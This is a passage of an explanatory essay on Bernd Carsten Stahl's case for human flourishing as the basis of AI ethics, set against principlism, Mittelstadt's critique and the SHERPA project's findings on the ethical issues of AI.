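# Bernd Carsten Stahl's case for human flourishing as the basis of AI ethics

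## Why Stahl finds lists of principles insufficient

Bernd Carsten Stahl, a scholar of technology ethics, proposes that AI ethics should start from one aim, which is for AI to help people flourish. To flourish is to live well by developing and using one's abilities in a society. Most published guidelines start from a list of principles such as fairness, transparency and privacy, but Stahl argues that such a list is not enough.

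According to a staff profile on the University of Nottingham's *AI at Nottingham* pages, Stahl spent ten years as an officer in the German army, began a doctorate in 1998, and then worked for two decades at De Montfort University in Leicester, including twelve years as director of its Centre for Computing and Social Responsibility. Stahl has been at Nottingham's School of Computer Science since 2022. While at De Montfort, Stahl coordinated SHERPA, a project on the ethics and human rights implications of AI and big data, funded by the European Union's Horizon 2020 research programme. A SHERPA flyer, *Shaping the ethical dimensions of smart information systems (SIS)* (2019), dates the project to 2018–2021. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists 11 partners from six European countries, drawn from universities, industry, civil society, standards bodies, ethics committees and the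 arts. Besides doing research, the partners undertook to advocate the solutions they judged most promising.

Stahl makes the argument in two 2021 publications. *Artificial intelligence for human flourishing*, a ten-author article (Stahl, Andreou and colleagues, 2021), reports SHERPA's research and sorts the ethical issues it found. The article names flourishing as the proper purpose of AI but gives it only a few paragraphs. Most of the philosophy is in Stahl's own book, *Artificial Intelligence for a Better Future*. Its third chapter, *Concepts of Ethics and Their Application to AI* (2021), contains the case against principles and the case for flourishing, and its fourth, *Ethical Issues of AI* (2021), covers the SHERPA findings.

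Both publications contrast principles with the older ethical theories. Consequentialism judges an action by its outcomes. Deontology, best known from Immanuel Kant, judges it by the agent's duty. Virtue ethics, associated with Aristotle, asks how to live well and what character that requires. In the article, Stahl and colleagues observe that the debate about AI makes little use of these theories. It relies instead on principlism, which works from a short list of mid-level principles, such as autonomy and justice, without choosing one underlying moral theory.

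### From medical research to AI guidelines

Principlism grew out of scandals in medical research. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the Nazi experiments on prisoners. In the United States, abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated, led Congress to set up a national commission on research ethics. The commission worked from 1974 to 1978 and produced the Belmont Report. Beauchamp (1994) recounts in *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics* that it tied each of its three principles to a practice: respect for persons to informed consent, beneficence to the assessment of risks and benefits, and justice to the selection of research subjects.

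Tom Beauchamp and James Childress were meanwhile writing *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, which appeared in 1979 and has since gone through eight editions. Their four principles are respect for autonomy (respecting people's capacity to decide for themselves), nonmaleficence (not causing harm), beneficence (providing benefits and balancing them against risks and costs) and justice (distributing benefits, risks and costs fairly). None of the four is absolute. Each is a firm obligation that gives way only when it conflicts with another obligation and does not outweigh it. (Stahl's chapter credits the Belmont Report with all four; the report has three.)

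Institutions then developed to support the approach. Ethics committees review research proposals, regional or national boards oversee the committees, and funders and publishers back the system with sanctions. In the book, Stahl sees this institutional strength as a central reason why AI guidelines took the same form.

Many organisations have adopted lists of principles for AI ethics. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines*, analysed 84 documents and found eleven principles. Transparency appears most often, in 73 documents, followed by justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence in 60, and then responsibility and privacy. The other six, in descending order, are beneficence, freedom and autonomy, trust, dignity, sustainability and solidarity. No principle appears in all 84 documents. By January 2024 the organisation AlgorithmWatch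 had counted 173 guidelines, which Yilma (2025), in *From Principles to Process*, cites as a sign of how little the bodies that write them talk to one another.

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI arranged its 2019 guidelines in tiers. At the top stand four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which roughly means that people can find out how a system reaches its results. From these the group derived seven requirements:

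- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- social and environmental wellbeing
- accountability

Stahl grants in the book that the appeal of lists of principles is easy to see. A committee can agree on a list without first settling whether Kant or Mill was right, hardly anyone objects to the individual principles, and medicine has long used such lists.

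### What medicine has and AI development lacks

In the article, Stahl and colleagues call the focus on principles limiting and rely on Mittelstadt's *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) for the reasons. Mittelstadt argues that principles work in medicine because four conditions support them, and that AI development has none of these conditions to a comparable degree.

Doctors share an aim, the health of the patient, and they have fiduciary duties, which oblige them to put the patient's interests first. AI development has no equivalent of the patient. A company may build a system for a court or an insurer and never deal with the people the system scores, and its fiduciary duties are to its shareholders. Mittelstadt concedes that hospitals face financial pressure too, but they operate under strict rules that keep it from overriding the patient's interests. Without a common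 goal like the patient's health, balancing public and private interests becomes a competitive task rather than a cooperative one.

Medicine also has a long history of refining its professional codes. The American Medical Association published its first code in 1847, with a paternalistic emphasis on doing patients good, and has revised it since as scandals and new treatments exposed its gaps. The codes of the two big computing associations, the ACM and the IEEE, remain short and theoretical by comparison. It is hard to write down what a good developer does, partly because of the nature of the work. Developers come from many disciplines, may never learn how their design choices affected people, and often work in teams where no single member understands the whole system.

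Principles are also hard to turn into decisions. Clinicians seldom reason directly from "beneficence". They follow hospital policies and precedents into which committees and professional bodies have already translated it. Methods exist for building values into AI designs, but researchers have tried them mainly in universities, and they add work and cost for commercial teams. Each step from principle to norm to technical requirement also involves a new moral choice, so consensus on the principle does not justify the resulting requirement.

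Fairness, the standard example, is an essentially contested concept, meaning that people who reason carefully and in good faith understand it differently because their political and philosophical beliefs differ. Suppose a bank automates its lending. One manager thinks fairness means that applicants with the same finances get the same answer. Another thinks it means that the system should not pass on the effects of past discrimination, which left some groups with worse finances. Both would sign a guideline that calls for fair AI. They would discover their disagreement when an engineer asked which of the two systems to build. Jobin and colleagues found this kind of disagreement throughout the documents they reviewed. The writers interpreted the eleven principles differently and based different recommendations on them.

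Finally, a negligent doctor can face a malpractice suit or lose the licence to practise. The ACM and the IEEE can expel a member, but in most countries that person can still write software.

This last part of Mittelstadt's argument is now dated. Mittelstadt wrote in 2019 that no unified regulatory framework for AI existed, but that the principled approach could count as a success if one emerged from AI ethics with clear fiduciary duties towards users and the people whose data the systems process. The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and Yilma describes the expert group's guidelines as a "way station" to it. This is probably the best example of principles having a real effect. But a statute does not give developers a common aim or a professional tradition, and Yilma points out that the United Kingdom had so far issued only a non-binding white paper, while the dominant approach in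 Africa was to adopt national strategies.

### The objections in Stahl's book

Mittelstadt worries that nothing makes developers translate the principles properly into practice and keep to them. One of Stahl's objections would stand even if they did. Biomedical ethics arose to protect patients and research participants, and it usually takes for granted that the research has a good goal, because the goal is human health. A committee that reviews a cancer trial asks about consent and risk, but does not need to ask whether a cure for cancer is worth having. Stahl sees no ground for making the same assumption about AI. Software that predicts which employees are likely to organise a union could be accurate, secure and well documented, but a procedure that examines only how people carry out a project would not address whether anyone should build it.

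The objection is slightly overstated, since most versions of the list include beneficence, which concerns what a project is good for. But the AI guidelines support Stahl to a surprising extent. Jobin and colleagues found that beneficence was the sixth most common principle, and that only the first five appeared in more than half of the documents. The EU expert group kept principles close to three of Beauchamp and Childress's but replaced beneficence with explicability, and included wellbeing only at a lower level, as one of seven requirements. Mittelstadt likewise noted that AI ethics initiatives largely do not question the legitimacy of particular applications or the business interests behind them.

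Stahl's other objection is that an unranked list of principles gives no guidance when two of them conflict, as transparency and privacy easily can. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert raised this objection against Beauchamp and Childress in 1990, in the article that coined "principlism" as a pejorative term. Both of Stahl's 2021 publications cite them without discussing the argument, which Annoni (2026) reconstructs in detail in *Principlism, common morality and the normative independence of biomedical ethics*.

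Clouser and Gert argue that a genuine principle is shorthand for a theory. Mill's principle of utility stands for utilitarianism, so someone unsure how to apply it can work out the answer from the theory. In their view, Beauchamp and Childress's principles have no such theory behind them, because autonomy comes from Kant, beneficence from Mill and justice from John Rawls, and those theories contradict one another. The principles are therefore only chapter headings that remind people of things worth considering. Clouser and Gert also complain that the principles mix up what morality requires with what it merely encourages. A doctor can always keep the rule "Do not deceive the patient", but "Promote the patient's autonomy" is an ideal that nobody could fulfil for everyone.

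Beauchamp's reply is that people must specify a principle before applying it, filling in details until it fits the circumstances. For example, when a physician treats patients and also runs a clinical study, beneficence requires both the best care for present patients and good data for the benefit of future ones. One specification forbids physicians to enrol their own patients. If that turns out to be against everybody's interest, a second allows the double role provided the physician discloses it, along with any conflict of interest. This new duty of disclosure makes the conflict manageable. Where specification does not settle the matter, people balance the principles against each other and test the results by how well they cohere with the moral judgements they are most confident in.

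Annoni thinks this answers half of the criticism, because it explains how principles get their content but not why one specification should have more authority than another. Two people can follow the procedure faithfully and reach opposite conclusions, with no impartial standard to decide between them. The people who specify the principles also usually belong to the profession concerned. Annoni does, however, side with Beauchamp and Childress on the mixing of rules and ideals. Health workers have positive duties to help that come from their professional role, and no general theory of morality could supply these duties by itself. This is a problem for AI, because if "beneficence" binds a nurse largely through the nurse's role, it binds a software developer far more loosely. As Mittelstadt points out, AI development lacks a comparable profession.

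Stahl also mentions, in a single sentence citing work by Doris Schroeder and others, the charge that principlism is too close to its American origins to hold across the world. Beauchamp would deny this, since he derives the principles from a "common morality" that all reasonable people share, though he also says that this morality rests on social conventions and historical traditions. Annoni's example suggests a better form of the complaint, that the problem is less where a list comes from than who gets to interpret it. The World Medical Association presents its code of ethics as universal, but doctors drafted and approved it with little involvement from the patients it concerns.

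### What principles can still do

Of the several defences of principles, Seger's (2022), which Yilma cites, deserves the most attention. Seger gives principles two functions. The first is to provide a starting point. "Do no harm" doesn't settle whether assisted suicide is acceptable, but it starts the debate from which precise rules can come. Critics such as Mittelstadt find principles inadequate for this function. The second is to shape a professional culture. The principle of respect for autonomy, for example, helped to move doctors away from assuming that they know best. A doctor can obey the rule on consent by just getting a signature, but one who has absorbed the principle will also make sure that the patient understands the operation. Because rules need a culture in which people believe in them, Seger recommends combining regulation with principles, and hopes that talk of fairness and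 explainability might weaken Silicon Valley's focus on efficiency and scale.

The medical history makes this plausible. Evidence from computing is thinner and less encouraging. In a 2018 study, McNamara and colleagues gave short ethical scenarios to software engineering students and professional developers, only some of whom saw the ACM's code of ethics. The responses showed no statistically significant difference in any scenario. Mittelstadt cites this study, as do Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas in *From AI Ethics Principles to Practices* (2024). Reading a code once is a poor test of a culture that takes years to form, so the result is evidence against codes as instructions more than against the cultural argument. A meta-analysis of research on codes of conduct, which Mittelstadt also cites, is consistent with both sides. Simply having a code made no measurable difference to how people behaved,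 but a code did reduce misconduct where the organisation enforced it and built it into its culture.

Two newer publications add arguments, but neither measures what developers do. Yilma argues that AI principles will have no meaningful impact on policy or industry without an institutional process to clarify and sustain them, and says it is unclear how much the many lists from civil society groups have influenced legislation. A 2026 literature review, *The ethics in sustainable AI*, notes in passing that responsible AI frameworks are often disconnected from one another and hard to implement.

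Others have tried to build the missing procedure. Taddeo and colleagues, writing about defence, propose an independent board that includes technical, legal and ethical experts, defence institutions, technology providers and representatives of civilians. The board first decides how finely to divide the life cycle of an AI system into stages, then interprets each principle as specific requirements for each stage, and finally sets criteria for balancing the principles in a given context. Without an independent board, developers may choose the most convenient interpretation of the principles, and an institution can pass hard moral decisions down to employees who lack the training for them. SHERPA's own researchers also wrote guidelines. Lundgren, Brey and colleagues (2019) produced one set for developing AI and big data systems and another for using them, and called both "operational" to distinguish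 them from abstract principles.

Such a board would answer much of Mittelstadt's objection, because his four differences between medicine and AI all concern the conditions in which principles are applied. Medicine gets useful guidance from much the same principles, so the principles themselves can hardly be at fault. A board could also help with contested words such as fairness. It cannot end the philosophical dispute about what fairness is, but it can decide what fairness requires of a particular lending system and publish its reasons. Stahl has since moved in this direction too. In *Embedding responsibility in intelligent systems*, Stahl (2023) criticises AI ethics for concentrating on specific issues and neglecting the wider system of organisations and technologies in which they arise.

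The problem of conflict is deeper, because it arises with any unranked list, in medicine as much as in AI. Institutions can make the choice between two principles legitimate and consistent, which may be enough in practice, but the grounds for the choice still have to come from outside the list. Stahl's point about purpose is the hardest to meet with better institutions alone, since members of a review board on the medical model would inherit the medical habit of not asking what the work is for. A longer list could include that question, but other items could then outweigh it, and Stahl wants people to use the purpose of a system as the standard for weighing everything else. Taddeo and colleagues come close to conceding this, since the criteria their board uses to balance principles depend on the system's purpose as well as its context.

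## What Stahl means by flourishing and how it should guide decisions

Stahl wants people to weigh everything else against the purpose of human flourishing, an idea much older than AI. Ancient Greek philosophers saw ethics as an attempt to work out how to live. In the third chapter of the book, Stahl writes that their major schools agreed that the cosmos had a purpose and that people lived well, and became happy, by fulfilling their role in society. In Aristotle's version, which is the best known, a living thing flourishes by excelling at whatever it is especially equipped to do. On this view, reason sets humans apart from other animals, so a person flourishes by reasoning well, both about what is true and about what to do.

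Stahl rejects the Greeks' acceptance of slavery and misogyny, and takes the idea from a modern author. Terrell Bynum, an American philosopher of computing, developed "flourishing ethics" for a society full of information technology. Bynum, in *Flourishing Ethics* (2006), summarises its Aristotelian core in five points:

1. Human flourishing is central to ethics.
2. People are social animals and can flourish only in a society.
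3. To flourish is to do excellently, and continuously, what one's nature especially equips one to do.
4. For human beings this means reasoning, which covers both gaining real knowledge and acting autonomously and justly.
5. Being ethical depends above all on deliberating well about one's goals, choosing a wise course of action and carrying it out.

Bynum uses "autonomy" to mean the capacity to deliberate about possible actions and then act on the result, and he calls it the key to flourishing. People who choose their own actions form their own characters over time. They can't do this alone, because knowledge, justice and law all come from living among other autonomous people.

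Stahl repeats the five points almost unchanged, but one difference in the fourth could matter a good deal for AI. Bynum writes that to know and to act justly *is* to flourish, while Stahl writes that people need to do these things *in order to* flourish. A system might plan someone's career, finances and diet better than that person could. The person may have lost nothing if reasoning is only a means to flourishing, but if it is part of flourishing, the system has taken over some of what makes their life good. Despite his wording, Stahl seems to agree with Bynum, since the book describes AI for flourishing as a tool that helps people identify worthwhile goals and pursue excellence in achieving them.

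Bynum's points are mostly about reason, while Stahl puts more weight on dependence and feeling. Infants need other people's care to survive and to learn the language through which human beings understand the world. People know and deeply feel that they are vulnerable and will die, and they recognise the same feeling in others. This makes empathy possible even with a stranger, however different. People also share hope, joy and some freedom to pursue projects of their own. Stahl sees ethics as a way of shaping the social world with these shared features in view. He concedes that some people have little or no empathy and that parts of the description fit some animals too.

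This addition fixes a weakness in the Greek idea, though Stahl does not say so. The claim that people should fulfil their role in society can be used to justify slavery, whereas a theory based on the vulnerability everyone shares has no obvious place for a lower class of human being.

People can flourish in different ways. Bynum's examples of people who can flourish include a diplomat, a farmer, a builder and a midwife. Stahl reasons that because people have different skills, and flourishing includes excellence in pursuing one's own goals, there are as many ways to flourish as there are combinations of skills. This makes the idea tolerant of different ways of living but harder to apply. For example, translation software might let a shopkeeper start trading abroad while taking away the work at which a translator excelled.

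### Three purposes of AI

Digital technology is so flexible that its designers cannot fix what people will use it for. Both 2021 publications therefore distinguish three purposes that people pursue with AI: efficiency, social control and human flourishing. Efficiency is the most prominent, and for a company it means lower costs and higher profits. The book cites a 2016 report to the US president suggesting that AI could double annual growth rates by 2035 in the countries analysed. Social control ranges from gentle "nudges" to surveillance and China's social credit system. Stahl also includes Cambridge Analytica's misuse of Facebook data to influence elections.

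These purposes overlap. In the book, Stahl points out that an efficient economy creates the wealth to pay for good things such as a move from coal to solar power, and that people can flourish in business. Control can also help people flourish, because people who live together need moral codes and some way to enforce them. One American campaign raised flu vaccination rates by 4.2% by prompting people to plan their vaccination. In the article, Stahl and colleagues conclude that the overall aim of AI should be to improve human lives, which leaves room for efficiency and control where they serve that aim. They see this as the European approach, and give the EU's data protection law as an example of a rule that may sacrifice some efficiency.

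Both publications show efficiency, control and flourishing as three overlapping circles of equal rank, which is a little misleading. Efficiency and control describe what a system does for whoever runs it, while flourishing is a reason for wanting or not wanting the system at all. Delivery software that shortens routes is efficient whether or not it improves anyone's life, so whether it contributes to flourishing is a further question.

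In the book, Stahl draws on several established theories to find out what promotes flourishing in practice. One is the capability approach, which may offer ways to measure flourishing. Another is critical theory, which goes back to the Frankfurt School and Marx's criticism of capitalism. Its central aim is emancipation, which includes meeting human needs and realising human potential, and Stahl finds this very close to flourishing. Critical theorists are experienced in identifying obstacles to it, especially in working conditions and the economic system, and they also try to change what they study.

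Responsible research and innovation (RRI), a European policy approach that aims to align research with society's values and needs, adds a process that Britain's engineering research council sums up as "anticipate, reflect, engage and act". Innovators and the public respond to each other while a technology is still being developed, and ask whether it is acceptable, sustainable and desirable. RRI also has a practical advantage because research funders and policymakers already know the term. Fondazione Bassetti, an Italian foundation that promotes responsible innovation, reviewed the book favourably in 2021 and saw its own field's values in Stahl's idea of flourishing.

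Critical theory fits less easily with responsible research and innovation (RRI) than Stahl suggests. RRI relies on asking people what they want, but critical theorists suspect that people often come to want what suits the powerful. If warehouse workers say in a consultation that they don't mind an AI system monitoring them, a follower of RRI has some reason to go ahead with it, while a critical theorist has a reason to ask what choice the workers had.

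### What flourishing should add to a list

Stahl expects flourishing to do three things that a list of principles does not. It should make people ask whether a technology is worth building. It should give them a common point of comparison when values conflict. And people across disciplines, countries and cultures should be able to agree on it, because AI is a global technology with local effects.

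Contact tracing during COVID-19 is a good test of the second claim, though neither publication analyses it in detail. Stahl wrote part of the book under lockdown, while people in Britain argued about apps for tracking and tracing infected people. The article presents contact tracing as proof that social control can serve flourishing. The book goes further and allows that even forced control through digital technology may do so if it saves lives and lets society function. The book's seventh chapter, *AI Ecosystems for Human Flourishing* (2021), returns to the apps as an example of a conflict between privacy campaigners and public health experts.

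Suppose a health ministry has to choose between two contact-tracing apps. One keeps the record of a person's contacts on that person's phone. The other sends it to a central database, which helps epidemiologists see where a virus is spreading but also lets the state reconstruct who met whom. An official with a list of principles would find that privacy favours the first app and beneficence the second. Autonomy is a reason to let people refuse either, and fairness is a reason to consider people without smartphones. These principles are all relevant, but if the list doesn't rank them, the official can't use it to decide which should prevail.

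Thinking about flourishing helps the official see why each principle matters. Health matters because people who are dead or gravely ill cannot pursue any goals, and because a long lockdown cuts everyone off from the company they need. Privacy matters because people who know that the state can see whom they meet may stop meeting anyone it disapproves of. The official can then compare these two kinds of damage to people's lives. It also follows that an app too few people install to slow the virus reduces privacy without any benefit, however securely it stores the data. A database created for an emergency is no longer justified once the emergency ends. And if acting autonomously is part of flourishing, a voluntary app is better than a compulsory one that works about equally well.

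The official still has to judge how many infections the database must prevent to justify the exposure. The risk is also uneven, since most people would lose little if the state knew their contacts, but an undocumented migrant or a journalist's source might lose a great deal. Two officials who both cared about flourishing could choose different apps. Beauchamp's method of specification could also produce most of the same tests, for example through a rule that health authorities may collect contact data only while doing so measurably slows an epidemic. Flourishing mainly adds an explanation of why such a rule is sensible.

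### Agreement and vagueness

Flourishing could help with only one of Mittelstadt's four differences between medicine and AI development. It could supply the common aim that AI development lacks, though a company that adopted it would still have to answer to its shareholders. The concept does not provide professional norms, methods for turning the aim into a design, or penalties for ignoring it. Stahl has to rely for these on the measures and institutions that the book proposes separately.

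Flourishing may be as contested an aim as fairness. If it means being satisfied with one's life, an AI companion may well help a lonely widower who talks to it every evening. But if Bynum is right that people flourish only in society, the companion may be keeping him from the company he needs. *Machine Love* (2023), a paper on how machine learning could support flourishing, notes that psychologists, philosophers and health researchers disagree widely about what flourishing is. Teubner (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, defines it as a condition in which lives, relationships, communities and their surroundings are good, whereas Bynum sees it as something people do. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (2026) takes its standard from a religious tradition.

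Stahl nevertheless believes that most people can endorse flourishing, because it commits them to no particular way of life or ethical theory. In the book, he asks who would say that they want to use AI to limit human flourishing. The article likewise suggests that most citizens of democratic states, and perhaps most human beings, could agree on this purpose. But hardly anyone opposes fairness either, and Mittelstadt's doubts about the consensus on fairness also apply to flourishing.

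The most serious difficulty with the account is that the more Stahl puts into the concept of flourishing, the more guidance it gives and the fewer people will agree to it. An employer who wants software to predict which workers will organise a union can argue that profitable firms create wealth and that wealth helps people to flourish. Stahl accepts that this is often true, so the aim of flourishing alone doesn't rule the software out. A critical theorist would object that the software holds the workers back, but that objection depends on a view of capitalism that many supporters of flourishing would reject. Bynum's five points also give the concept more content, but a reader who doesn't accept that reasoning is the core of a good life can reject them.

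The claim that flourishing ethics works across cultures has the same problem. Bynum argues that people don't have to be ancient Greeks to admire courage or temperance, and he sees similarities between flourishing ethics and Taoism and Buddhism. A later paper, *Global ethics for the digital age* (2021), calls flourishing ethics a "family" of similar theories that people can apply in many cultures. But theories in the same family can differ a lot, so people who agree on the name may still disagree about the content. Bynum also makes autonomy the key to flourishing, though it is one of the principles criticized as too American.

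Some evidence supports Stahl's view. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) reports that large international surveys of flourishing find patterns common to many countries, such as the importance of social connection, along with trade-offs that depend on context. So the broad ingredients of a good life may be widely shared even if their proportions are not. That would be enough to condemn some uses of AI but not to settle close cases.

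Another objection is that Stahl's approach focuses too narrowly on humans. Fiorella Battaglia, a philosopher at the University of Salento, criticises AI ethics in general for its anthropocentric assumptions. Bynum's theory has a second part that covers every physical entity in the universe, but the five points Stahl uses come from the part about people. Laukkonen and colleagues, by contrast, include ecological flourishing in their aim.

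### Who decides what counts

A public standard of the good life also risks paternalism. Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, want AI systems to actively support flourishing. But they warn that such a system could contain hidden values, push its users towards a narrow set of goals and present this as kindness. They are not writing about Stahl, but their warning applies to his book's favourable treatment of nudging, which he admits is contentious. They propose letting users and communities decide which goals a system should help them with. This could work well for a personal assistant, but it is less useful for a central contact-tracing database, where one decision applies to the whole population.

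In the article, Stahl and colleagues concede that their position has the disadvantage of "muddying the waters", because it is hard to say what counts as flourishing and who determines it. Stahl also grants in the book's fourth chapter that people in a pluralistic world may not agree on what is good. Stahl's main reply, in the seventh chapter, is that the question is inherently open. Whether people are flourishing is partly an empirical matter, and the answer changes as their moral views change. Societies already differ widely in their privacy laws, for example. The EU has detailed rules on data protection, while Chinese law protects citizens' data from abuse by third parties but not from the government.

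Stahl concludes that societies have to keep debating what flourishing requires. Much of this debate can take place through democratic politics and public engagement in which researchers listen as well as explain. Stahl acknowledges that particular interests can hijack such exercises and that they may not represent the people they claim to. The chapter also recommends exploring disagreement openly rather than engineering a consensus. In the article, Stahl and colleagues point to discourse ethics, which seeks to settle questions of fact and value through a continuing exchange of arguments.

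This is a reasonable reply, but it relies mostly on the procedure rather than the concept of flourishing. A good procedure could equally settle what fairness requires, as the independent board that Taddeo and colleagues propose would. The reply also depends on people being free to disagree, because public debate is no safeguard where the government controls it. For example, the stated aim of China's social credit system is to reward the trustworthy and discipline the untrustworthy, and an official could easily add that people flourish in a trustworthy society.

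Stahl allows that other terms, such as fairness, equality or dignity, could denote similar aims. He thinks it matters more that anyone who intervenes in the development of AI states an ethical aim openly, so that others can check the results against it. This is good advice, but it is a much weaker claim than that AI ethics should rest on flourishing in particular.

### A principle after all?

Stahl and colleagues call flourishing an "ethical principle", although their article is subtitled "Beyond principles for machine learning". If flourishing is just another AI principle, it is hard to distinguish from beneficence, the commitment to benefiting humanity. *AI4People*, a 2018 synthesis of six sets of AI principles, found that this commitment was typically listed first. The IEEE, for instance, called for human well-being to take priority in all system designs.

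Flourishing adds something new only if it ranks above the other principles. It can then help resolve conflicts between them, but it also starts to resemble consequentialism, especially when the article explains it as improving human lives. Bynum mentions the standard objection to utilitarianism, that following it can lead to terrible injustices. A government that tried only to maximise flourishing could face the same objection if it ruined a few people's lives to improve many others. *Machine Love* and Laukkonen and colleagues both warn against treating flourishing as a quantity to maximise.

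Stahl avoids this partly by letting people go on using other theories, such as deontology and utilitarianism. Bynum likewise hopes to deepen the traditional theories without replacing them. But a Kantian and a utilitarian may disagree about a compulsory tracing app, and an aim compatible with both theories cannot settle their disagreement. Clouser and Gert made much the same complaint about principlism.

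Human rights offer firmer protection. In the fourth chapter, Stahl treats upholding them as a condition of flourishing, which suggests that a government could not justify violating them by pointing to benefits elsewhere. Teubner also adds "non-compensatory" safeguards, meaning limits that gains in other areas cannot offset. These limits are effectively principles, since they restrict what anyone may do for the sake of flourishing. They can also conflict with each other, as the rights to privacy and to life may in a pandemic.

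## What the SHERPA study found and how it sorts ethical issues

The aim of human flourishing does not by itself show which problems of AI need attention or who should deal with them. For this the ten-author article relies on SHERPA's research into what people who build, use or study AI regard as its ethical issues. Stahl and colleagues thought that much of the existing literature was "anecdotal or speculative", so they combined five kinds of research:

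- ten case studies of organisations, with 22 interviewees, carried out in 2018 and 2019
- five scenarios set less than five years ahead, on social care, information warfare, education, transport and predictive policing, which the researchers revised in workshops with stakeholders
- an ethical analysis based on the philosophical literature
- a human rights analysis based mainly on European law
- a technical analysis of how people misuse machine-learning systems, how attackers can manipulate them and how criminals could exploit them

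They also used the first round of a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer several rounds of questions anonymously and see a summary of the answers before each new round. SHERPA invited 231 experts and received 145 responses, 41 of which had enough information to analyse.

The case studies covered 13 organisations in seven European countries (Ryan, Antoniou and colleagues, 2021, *Research and Practice of AI Ethics*). The organisations included a Cypriot company that used connected devices to monitor employees, a German agribusiness, a Dutch municipality and an Austrian firm that searched social media for signs of strikes or protests that might disrupt supply chains.

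Some figures differ between SHERPA's publications. In the fourth chapter of the book, Stahl gives 42 interviewees instead of 22. The figure of 22 is more plausible, because Ryan and colleagues' case-by-case lists add up to only 24 interviewees, and one organisation appears in two cases. Stahl's book also reports that 250 experts were invited to the survey and 93 took part. *Delphi Study Report* (Santiago, Stahl and colleagues, 2020) puts the number who agreed to take part at about 100, so the 145 responses probably include repeated attempts by the same people. All the accounts give 41 usable responses, about 18% of the experts invited.

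### What the organisations worried about

The article's main results table shows which of 26 kinds of issue came up in each case. Privacy came up in all ten cases, security and transparency in nine each, and the use of personal data in eight. Freedom and human contact came up in only one case each. The experts in the Delphi survey had similar concerns. Asked for the three most important issues, they most often named lack of transparency (19 mentions), followed by lack of privacy and by bias and discrimination (17 each), and then the loss of human decision-making (12).

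A mark in the table means only that an issue came up. For instance, privacy is marked for the case study on sustainable development, although some interviewees said it was not a problem for them, because their data contained no personal information.

Privacy also meant different things in different organisations. At the agribusiness, it concerned data about farmers and their land, planting and harvests. At a Dutch energy company it concerned smart meter readings, and at the Austrian firm it concerned people's social media posts. These concerns call for different measures. Encryption can stop a thief from reading meter data, but it doesn't settle whether a firm should analyse people's posts to predict a protest. In the article, Stahl and colleagues observe that people often assume protecting data is enough to protect privacy, and that this assumption is contested.

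The organisations mostly treated ethics as a matter of security and data protection, and looked for technical ways to meet their legal duties. Stahl, Antoniou and colleagues (2021), in *Organisational responses to the ethical issues of artificial intelligence*, describe measures such as encryption, removing or replacing names, and having outside testers look for weaknesses. One company sent its own staff fake phishing emails. The interviewees who knew most about computer security were more cautious about relying on such measures. Some organisations also had ethics boards or consulted stakeholders, but nobody mentioned risk management, impact assessments or human rights policies in connection with AI ethics. Stahl and his colleagues rightly warn that the organisations may have had these things without thinking of them as ethics.

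Two of the cases show how much depends on whom an organisation feels responsible to. A health insurance company said it was responsible to the organisation that supplied its data, but not to the people the data described. This is close to Mittelstadt's point that AI development has no equivalent of the patient. The Austrian firm, by contrast, would not give any single customer exclusive access to its data on social unrest, unless the purpose was to protect human rights or reduce the risk that someone would suppress the unrest. It had built human rights into its ethics framework partly because Austrian public funding required this.

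Stahl and colleagues conclude that the issues in the academic literature also arise in practice. The method made this result more likely. Before the interviews, SHERPA's project leader drew up a checklist of 17 potential issues to guide the researchers. At a workshop after the interviews, the team dropped two and added eleven, so 15 of the final 26 came from the original checklist. The additions include transparency, responsibility and algorithmic bias, so the interviews did change the list, but these three issues were not new to the literature either.

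### From ethical issues to legal rights

The human rights analysis examines which of these concerns European law already covers. It distinguishes rights that people have on ethical grounds from political declarations of those rights, such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and from rights in binding law. Europe's two main binding human rights instruments are the Council of Europe's European Convention on Human Rights and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

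The paper lists 22 entries, from human dignity to consumer protection, and matches them to articles in these two texts. Freedom of movement appears twice. All 22 are in the Charter, and nine are also in the Convention. For example, privacy falls under Article 8 of the Convention and Article 7 of the Charter, while the Charter has a separate article on personal data. Each right came up in at least one case study or scenario. Stahl and colleagues infer that many ethical issues of AI "may well be open to adjudication in a court of law".

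This result is useful because courts can order remedies, unlike ethics guidelines. But the article makes it look easier to take an issue to court than it is. The Convention binds states, and the Charter mainly binds EU institutions and member states when they apply EU law. So an employee monitored by a private company would usually have to rely on more specific legislation that puts the right into effect, such as the EU's data protection law. The list of rights also covers some issues much better than others. Discrimination and privacy have clear equivalents, but nothing on the list corresponds directly to sustainability or the power of large technology companies.

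### Three classes of issue

Stahl and colleagues found too many issues, and too many proposals for dealing with them, for anyone to keep track of. They therefore sorted the issues into three classes and asked which governance mechanisms suited each. A governance mechanism is any means of steering how AI is built or used, from a developer's code of conduct to a law. They distinguish mechanisms for individuals, organisations and policymakers.

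The first class consists of issues specific to machine learning, including privacy, security, bias and lack of transparency. They arise because machine-learning systems need large amounts of data and many are opaque. Even experts cannot tell how such a system used a personal profile to reach a decision about a mortgage or parole. Stahl and colleagues think these issues are often the easiest to address, because much can be done within a project or an organisation. Developers can test a system and review its design, their employer can assess its effects on data protection and follow security standards, and legislation already governs personal data.

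Bias is harder to deal with than data protection, since people may not know what to look for. Most people agree that a recruitment system should not reject women for being women. But a medical system might treat patients differently according to blood type, or a dating service might favour tall people. Stahl and colleagues ask how anyone would know to check for such patterns and whether the patterns would be wrong, but they leave both questions open. They do not apply the idea of flourishing here, though it would be a good place to do so, for example by asking whether patients with one blood type get worse care as a result.

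The second class is about living in a digital world. It covers the effects of AI on employment, the distribution of its costs and benefits, autonomous weapons, and the economic and political power of the companies that own the technology. These issues depend less on how machine learning works than on how societies use technology. A developer who can correct a biased recruitment tool still cannot decide how a country should share the gains from automation. The article therefore assigns these issues mainly to the policy level. Competition, consumer protection and human rights law may already address them in part, and new legislation may have to address the rest. Organisations and individuals have a supporting role.

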